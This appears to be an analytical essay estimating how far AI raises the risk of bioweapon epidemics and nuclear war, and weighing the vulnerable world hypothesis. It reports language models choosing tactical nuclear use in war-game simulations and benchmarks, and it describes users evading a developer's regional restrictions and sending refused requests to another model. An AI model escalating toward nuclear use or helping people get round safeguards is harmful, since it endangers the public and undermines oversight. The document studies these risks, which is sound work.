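In trials that used written tasks, the earliest found the weakest effects. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had people draft plans for an attack. One AI model slightly raised the plans' scores and another slightly lowered them, though both were public versions that often refused to help. That year, OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions with 50 experts and 50 students. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but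 neither increase was statistically significant.

The significant gain among experts is much more recent. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. The recent gain suggests that better models help more, but the tasks differed too much between trials to measure a trend.

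### How far the laboratory result carries over

The Active Site trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had equipment and materials at hand, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Both groups worked under these conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the conditions made AI's effect look larger or smaller.

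Participants may also have used AI badly. Despite four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though uploading one is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

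More practice using AI might have improved the results. The people who used AI most were no more likely than others to succeed at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that practice doesn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked AI for help more often.

The trial was also limited to novices. Experts can recognise wrong answers and may need help with only one part of a project, so AI could become dangerous in their hands first. In Righetti's model, however, PhDs account for only about a tenth of the added risk.

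No laboratory trial of trained people had appeared by mid-2026. Experts differ so much in experience that two small groups could be badly matched. One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and then compare that expert's two results.

The trial's models were also out of date by the time its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. One of the organisers, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counted four new leading models released while the trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million.

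The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could strengthen the safeguards. This wouldn't work for a model with open weights, because the developer can't take back the weights once they are released. The essay also points out that the next trial will be easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed without AI.

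### Newer models and expert users

The most recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. For the September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating from biology experts was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Biologists who had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher.

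In another exercise, five teams spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with specialists in using AI. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were generalists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

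These exercises had no control group, so they can't measure how much AI changed the rate of success, which is needed for a risk model. People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them, as the AI group's falling confidence in the Active Site trial suggests. Still, the results are consistent with AI helping a competent biologist do some of a specialist's work, at least on paper.

Models released since then seem only modestly better at biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The teams had two working days (16 hours), so the estimate implies that the model made them about seven times as fast. But no report scored above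 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 compares AI models' scores with those of experts. On a test about laboratory protocols, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% and experts scored 54%. Such comparisons measure how much a model knows, which may be very different from how much it helps someone.

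The newer cards add evidence that AI helps trained people plan and research a project. They don't measure how often novices using late-2026 models would succeed in a laboratory. An analyst who needs that figure could start from the Active Site result and use judgment to decide how far to raise the upper end of its range. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so as a precaution it applies the safeguards it would use if the model could.

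### Misuse attempts

Trials can't show who would try to misuse AI in the real world. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical, partly because safety filters had limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models.

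Anthropic also searched thirty days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the five cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

A count of misuse attempts can't measure added risk, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Suppose a company finds ten dangerous projects in a year, all of which would have gone ahead just as quickly without its model. The model added no risk in those cases. A single undetected project that succeeds only because of AI could add more risk than all ten. The count is even harder to interpret when other AI models are available. In one of the disclosed cases, the developers of a service for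 researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

The number of known attempts also depends on how closely a company looks for them. Better monitoring could raise the count even if misuse were falling. Some users in Anthropic's cases reached Claude through services that don't retain data, which makes misuse harder to find. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't representative.

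The cases are better evidence about who wants AI's help. They show that researchers with links to states, some of whom probably already have dangerous pathogens, will go to some trouble to use American AI models. Neither the Active Site trial nor Righetti's model covers such people. Estimating the risk that AI adds through them would require knowing how much further or faster their work went because of AI, which a trial with novices can't measure.

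## What AI adds to the risk of nuclear war

AI could add to the risk of an epidemic by helping more people to start one. The risk of nuclear war has to be estimated differently, because nine states already have nuclear weapons and a chatbot can't supply a novice with the material for a bomb. The main uncertainty is whether a leader will decide to use those weapons. Researchers can't run a randomized trial of AI's effect on that decision, so they have to identify the events that might lead to it and estimate how AI changes each one.

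### From crisis to nuclear war

Three quantities make up most of the yearly risk:

yearly chance of nuclear use = serious crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a war between nuclear powers × chance that such a war turns nuclear.

Suppose a serious crisis happens every eight years, one in five becomes a war between nuclear powers, and one in ten of those wars turns nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear use is then 0.125 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.25%. The first two figures imply a war between nuclear powers every forty years. That fits the past eighty years if we count two such wars, the Kargil War of 1999 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the 2025 fighting as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

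The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the two wars provide little evidence for correcting it. Neither turned nuclear, but even if three in four such wars did, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that two in a row stayed conventional. Estimating the risk of a war that kills 10 million people also requires multiplying by the chance that nuclear use, once begun, grows that large.

If AI changes each of the three quantities by some factor, the risk ratio is the product of those factors. But events don't always follow this order. In the Carnegie Endowment workshops on nuclear escalation, Kwong and colleagues let participants skip steps. The participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then.

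A false alarm could cause a launch even when there is no war. To estimate this risk, the analyst multiplies the number of serious false alarms per year by the chance that a leader launches because of one, then adds the product to the result of the chain.

| Mechanism | What it mainly affects | How AI could raise the risk | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry over AI | Number of crises | Leaders fear falling behind for good | Rivals find it easier to agree on AI than on weapons |
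| False information | Chance of war | Fabricated images mislead leaders | Better analysis exposes fabrications |
| Faster decisions and AI advice | Chance of war and of nuclear use | Leaders have less time, or get aggressive advice | Leaders see more options and their own errors |
| Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers | Chance of nuclear use | A state fears losing its weapons and fires first | States can check that rivals keep to treaties |
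| Cyberattack on command systems | Chance of nuclear use | Leaders lose contact with their forces | Defenders find weaknesses first |
| Early warning | False alarms | Leaders trust a mistaken system | The system makes fewer mistakes |

### Rivalry, false information and automated threats

Peter Singer (the scholar of future warfare, not the philosopher) argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that competition over AI makes governments feel less secure. In earlier arms races, a country could be far behind and still deter its rival. China still deters the United States today with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700. With AI, leaders may believe that even a small lead is decisive and permanent.

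A state that expects to fall behind permanently has a reason to attack while it still can. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the dangers of a race to build AI that matches people at most tasks.

The evidence for this mechanism consists of official statements and historical comparisons. The American national security strategy claims that AI "will decide the future", but that doesn't show that any government has taken more military risks because of AI. Much of the recent tension has other causes, which are easier to identify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it.

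False information could turn a crisis into a war. Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and helped to spread them. Fabricated images therefore do reach people who control nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear whether one has ever changed a decision about war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

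If AI causes extra crises, they may be milder than the others and so less likely to lead to war. Suppose that without AI there would be ten crises in eighty years, two of which would become wars, and that false information adds five more, each with a 4% chance of war. The number of crises rises by half, but the expected number of wars rises only from 2 to 2.2. An analyst who applied the original one-in-five chance to all fifteen crises would predict three wars, making the same mistake as someone who assumes that novice attackers succeed as often as experienced ones.

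Automated threats could affect all three parts of the chain. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Handing the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain with a nuclear attack if it came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

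Backing down makes the current crisis less likely to become a war. But if automated threats work, states may make them more often, causing more crises, and if the other side doesn't back down, nuclear use becomes more likely. The experiment measured only part of this, and its participants were answering questions about an imaginary invasion, with no ally in danger and no voters to face.

### Pressure to fire first

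Nuclear powers deter one another by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. A state that could lose all its weapons in a surprise attack may feel it has to fire early in a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could make hidden weapons much easier to find, and the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* discusses whether future AI could make submarines easy to detect.

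AI would need to be extremely good at finding hidden launchers for an attacker to disarm a rival. If the rival has twelve, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding each, that chance must be very high for the attacker to be likely to find them all.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all twelve |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 99% | 89% |

AI could therefore improve tracking for years with little effect on a state's ability to strike back, and then weaken that ability quickly. The launchers' chances of being found may not be independent, since one new sensor might reveal them all. Leaders may also become alarmed long before tracking is good enough to weaken their ability to strike back.

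The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence on tracking mobile launchers, but none on finding submarines. According to Singer, American and Israeli forces used AI to sort through hundreds of thousands of moving objects, and the United States alone struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Yet Iran kept hiding missiles and American drones kept hunting for them, so the tracking was far from complete. The evidence also may not apply to Russia or China, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and much weaker air defences than either country.

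Leaders may also have less time to decide. Singer estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. He expects this to fall to less than ten minutes because hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later. He counts this as an effect of AI because AI helps to steer the weapons. But an estimate of the risk AI adds should include only the time lost because of AI. If countries would have built similar weapons with older guidance systems, most of the lost time should be counted as part of the existing risk.

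Cyberattacks are a danger because a leader who might lose contact with the nuclear forces has a reason to launch sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI could create new threats to command systems, but accepts that AI could also improve their defences. Defensive use has already begun, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of American nuclear command. Attackers and defenders both keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which side gains more from AI.

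### The King's College London simulations

The most widely reported evidence about AI and nuclear decisions comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

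In each turn, a player assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players acted at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player who escalated further gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the player responsible knew it was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine could run for up to 40 turns.

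Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
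| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950) above tactical nuclear use (450). The published rate counts every game in which a player reached 450 or higher, so it may include games in which players only made threats. In one game, Claude chose the strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

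The rules also rewarded escalation. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could hope to win by being the only one to choose it, which real leaders can't expect. Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal too. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

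Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got different results from a much larger test, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models about 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

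The 95% and 2% figures differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 1.9% of decisions, the highest rate in Jensen and colleagues' test, and each decision were independent, 45% of games that long would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the rules, scenarios and models.

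Neither test had a human control group, so they can't show whether AI is more dangerous than the people it would advise. Both papers cite an earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models tended to be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. People's judgment isn't very reliable either. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that several common biases increased support for nuclear strikes. For example, people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use when more American troops were expected to die.

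### Whether leaders would follow AI advice

Singer's main objection to the simulations is that no leader would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because politicians trust their own judgment and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up power. An American law calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must keep control of them. Singer adds that there has been no nuclear war to train AI on, and that opponents could manipulate the data it receives. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

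These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon launch missiles on its own. But the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system came close to automating retaliation. If it had detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would have passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control.

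AI could also influence people's decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting options. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) reports early signs that existing AI systems are starting to shape governments' decisions about whether and when to go to war. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so he and Singer disagree less than the headlines suggest.

The effect on the risk depends on how much weight leaders give to AI, which no simulation between AI models can measure. Suppose the chance that a war turns nuclear is 10% when leaders use their own judgment and 95% when they do what an AI model recommends. If they follow AI in 1% of wars, the overall chance is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 95%, or 10.85%, and the risk ratio is about 1.09. If they follow it in 10% of wars, the ratio is 1.85. If they never follow it, the ratio is 1, however aggressive its recommendations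 are.

It is unclear how far AI has entered nuclear command. Scharre and Depp say nuclear command is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses of AI in the American military. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says the United States, Russia and China are integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since nuclear infrastructure includes cybersecurity and communications as well as decisions to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a 2025 meeting whose participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in these systems.

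### Better warning, verification and crisis analysis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty judged it to be a false alarm. AI might prevent such errors because it can process large amounts of sensor data quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), explain that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer missed attacks would also help deterrence, because an enemy would have less hope that a surprise attack would succeed.

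Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly argues for using AI to process and verify warnings and present them to decision-makers. Hypersonic weapons leave leaders less time to respond, and faster verification could recover some of the lost time.

Greater accuracy could also make people trust the system too much. If AI halves the number of serious false alarms but makes leaders three times as likely to launch in response to each one that remains, the risk from false alarms rises by half. Independent checks would help. If two independent sensor systems each wrongly report an attack on one day in a thousand, both will do so on one day in a million. That protection shrinks if one AI model processes both systems' data, because a single error could affect both reports.

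AI might also help countries verify arms-control treaties. The tracking that threatens hidden launchers could help inspectors count them, and a government that can detect cheating has less reason to assume the worst about a rival's arsenal, which would mean fewer crises. The benefit is limited for now because New START has expired and no treaty replaces its limits on American and Russian forces. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreements about AI in nuclear systems than for other agreements about AI or nuclear technology.

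In a crisis, AI could help leaders understand an opponent and consider more options. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how specialised models could each do part of this work, such as mapping the ways a conflict might escalate. People's biases can increase their support for nuclear strikes, so even an imperfect AI adviser might improve some decisions.

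In Payne's games, the models usually predicted their opponents well. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000. But the models made some of their worst errors just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

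AI advice may also change when a leader asks the same question again. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such models could still help list options, but a leader who asked only once might mistake a chance result for a firm recommendation.

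Some of the models' apparent hostility came from the limited choices they were given. Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, rejected arms-control agreements about 70% of the time when they could only accept or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few of these questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, which negotiators would probably find more useful than a yes or no.

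### Forecasts and a worked example

Few forecasts quantify any part of this risk. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), Wehsener, Walker and colleagues asked Metaculus's professional forecasters whether neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command systems by 2028. The median estimate was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

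These figures are lower than the probabilities forecasters would give for the use itself, because the question counted it only if the public learned of it by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of using neural networks in this way and a 35% chance of the public finding out, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 10%. The question also covered modest uses, such as removing noise from signals. The forecasts don't measure the risk of nuclear war, which adopting AI could raise or lower.

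The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues comes closer to measuring AI's effect, because respondents estimated how much the risk would fall if five nuclear powers gave up high-risk AI in their command systems. Experts estimated a 20% reduction, and superforecasters estimated 7%. If the policy removed all of AI's effect and changed nothing else, the experts' estimate implies a risk ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and the superforecasters' implies about 1.08. These ratios leave out AI's other effects, such as false information and rivalry.

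Suppose, then, that AI raises the chance that a war turns nuclear by a quarter, and that better crisis analysis lowers the chance that a crisis becomes a war by a tenth. The number of crises stays the same. The risk ratio is

1 × 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125.

The yearly chance of nuclear use in the earlier example rises from 0.25% to about 0.28%, so AI adds about 0.03 percentage points. The analyst has to multiply the two changes (1.25 × 0.9), which gives an increase of 12.5%. Subtracting 10% from 25% would wrongly give 15%. Crisis analysis would have to lower the chance of war by a fifth to cancel the harmful effect.

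The added risk also depends on the baseline. Experts forecast a 0.24% chance per year of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, while superforecasters forecast 0.05%. The same ratio adds 0.03 percentage points to the experts' forecast and about 0.006 to the superforecasters'. Both forecasts already include some risk from AI, so they are only rough baselines.

No experiment measures these multipliers. The simulations show what AI models choose under particular rules, and the surveys show how people respond to imaginary crises. Neither shows how much AI changes the number of real crises or the decisions of real leaders. If each of the three multipliers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5, the risk ratio could range from about 0.5 to 3.4, meaning AI might roughly halve the risk of nuclear war or more than triple it.

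## The argument that technological progress raises every catastrophic risk

AI affects nuclear war mainly through leaders' decisions, and epidemics mainly through the number of people able to start one. A more general argument skips such details and goes straight to technology as a whole:

1. Technology increases what people can do.
2. Some of what it lets them do is destructive.
3. Over time, destructive power gets cheaper and reaches more people.
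4. Some of those people will use it.
5. So technological progress raises the risk of catastrophe.
6. AI speeds up progress in every field, so it raises every catastrophic risk.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The next two are true of only some technologies. The fifth doesn't follow even if the first four are true, because progress also improves defences. If one invention doubles the number of people who attempt an attack and another halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. Premises 1 to 4 support a gross increase in risk, but whether there is a net increase depends on how defences change.

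### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been drawn.

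Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently change what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

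Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, 120 times the 10 million deaths often used as a threshold for catastrophe. Bostrom distinguishes four ways devastation could happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
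| 2a | Powerful actors gain an incentive to cause enormous harm | A state can safely destroy its rival by striking first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain an incentive to do slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times more than they really do |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into another form of matter |

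Only Type 1 depends on more people gaining destructive power. If AI made hidden missiles much easier to find, the danger would be closer to Type 2a, because it would change the incentives of states that already have the weapons.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation could survive if people changed the default condition or developed a protective technology in time. The hypothesis also has no timeframe, so someone could accept it and still think that the risk over the next ten years is tiny. It therefore can't supply a yearly probability for an estimate of added risk.

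In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen uses the related term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive technologies that are almost impossible to govern. He also describes the opposing Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any such technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

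Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on a society's defences as well as on physics. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In his view, the great powers of 1900 could not have threatened humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, and by 2026 smaller groups could plausibly cause world-changing destruction through bioengineering. Nielsen's question is more useful for estimating added risk, because an analyst can also ask how vulnerable the world would be on the same date without AI.

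The record of past inventions can't show whether the urn contains a black ball. Suppose people have drawn N balls and none was black. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of N/(2N + 1) that the next N will include a black one, which is almost exactly 50% whether N is a thousand or a million. As with nuclear war, someone who starts with a 50% chance that the urn has no black balls gets a very different answer. After 1,000 safe draws, they would put the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 at about 0.05%. Both calculations also assume that later inventions are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which the third premise denies.

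### Knowledge, materials and motives

Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample to the third premise. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, only nine states have them. Nielsen identifies the bottleneck as fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, which is hard to produce and which the nuclear states control fairly well. Lack of knowledge is a smaller obstacle. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, remarked in a 1974 book that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs.

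AI that only spread knowledge would therefore do little to spread nuclear weapons. AI could do more by speeding up research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Bostrom thinks it would be sensible to discourage such research, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly compensate for making nuclear weapons easier to build.

Biology may be different. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. AI might make that research easier, although it did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The same advance in AI could therefore add far more to one risk than to another.

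The fourth premise is about motives. Bostrom argues that in a large enough population, somebody will be willing to do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating. How much the number of such people matters depends on how easy destruction has become. In Righetti's model of attacks by individuals, attacks are rare and one success is enough to start an epidemic, so halving the number of willing people halves the risk.

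Bostrom considers a world where a new technology already lets an average person kill at least a million people. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a move of 0.3 of a step down this range, which lowers the chance of devastation by 0.3/5, or 6 percentage points.

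If AI doubled the number of people willing and able to carry out an attack, it would double the risk in a model like Righetti's but add only about 6 percentage points in this one. Someone who already believes that the world is extremely vulnerable should therefore expect more attackers to add less risk.

### Whether defence keeps up

People have learned to live with some very dangerous technologies. Nielsen points out that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in fifty years. Matches are still dangerous, but people have reduced the risk from fire by changing building materials, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes.

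Aviation became safer partly because a crash immediately costs the airline and the manufacturer a great deal of money. Markets provide much less safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. A catastrophe would likewise harm mostly third parties, and the developer of the dangerous technology would bear only a tiny fraction of the harm. Defending against catastrophes often requires a whole society to coordinate, and Nielsen expects institutions to move more slowly than technology.

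Wealth should help reduce catastrophic risk, because richer people can afford more protection. Clancy describes two economic models, by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020), in which a society shifts its efforts towards safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less and less to people while staying alive matters as much as ever.

Under Clancy's own assumptions, the shift could be large. He values a year of healthy life at 2 units at today's income, and a 1% rise in income for a year at about 0.01 units. Someone should then be willing to give up about 0.2% of a year's income to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing that year. If incomes quadrupled, the year would be worth 2 + ln 4, or about 3.4 units, and the person should be willing to give up about 0.34% of the higher income, which is nearly seven times as much money.

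The evidence fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. A growing share of research and overall spending has gone to health, and the cost of complying with major American safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. However, most of this money protects people from ordinary illness and accidents. People can't individually buy a lower chance of nuclear war the way they can buy better medical care.

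A more advanced weapon sometimes makes war less likely. Missile submarines probably did so during the Cold War, although they made a nuclear war potentially more destructive. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. The submarines then gave both sides weapons that could survive a surprise attack, which removed much of the reason to strike first. Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists widely credit this change with making the Cold War more stable.

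Forecasts don't support a steady rise in every risk either. Clancy used the 2022 forecasting tournament to calculate the average yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity.

| Pathogen | Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Genetically engineered | Specialists | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
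| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups' answers imply that the risk from engineered pathogens will rise until 2050 and then fall. The superforecasters' answers also imply a steady fall in the risk from other pathogens, which contradicts the claim that progress raises every risk. This is weak evidence because only 14 participants were biosecurity specialists and most of the changes are small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. The drop after 2050 could also mean that people don't raise their answers enough when asked about longer periods.

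### Antidotes

Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis who favour open, rapid progress argue that most dangerous technologies have an antidote, and that the danger comes from inventing them in the wrong order. If people draw balls from the urn one at a time, a black ball, or dangerous technology, has a 50% chance of coming out before its antidote. Drawing several at once lowers that chance, because the two may come out together. With 100 balls in the urn, it falls to about 45% if people draw ten at a time and about 25% if they draw 50. On this model, broader progress reduces the danger, but not by much unless a large share of all future technology arrives together.

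The critics add that faster progress shortens the wait when an antidote comes after the danger. If the gap would have been twenty years, research ten times as fast would cut it to two.

But an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have made it and put it to use. If that takes another five years and doesn't speed up, the unprotected period falls from 25 years to seven, not to two and a half. Defence can also be harder than attack, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defence has to work everywhere and all the time. On the other hand, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, so defenders usually have much more money and talent.

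A deeper disagreement is about whether there is a defence against every danger. The critics think a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, and only the path there is dangerous. Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities could be permanent, because destruction might keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances. He suggests there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions. Nobody can test either view, since both are about technologies that don't exist yet.

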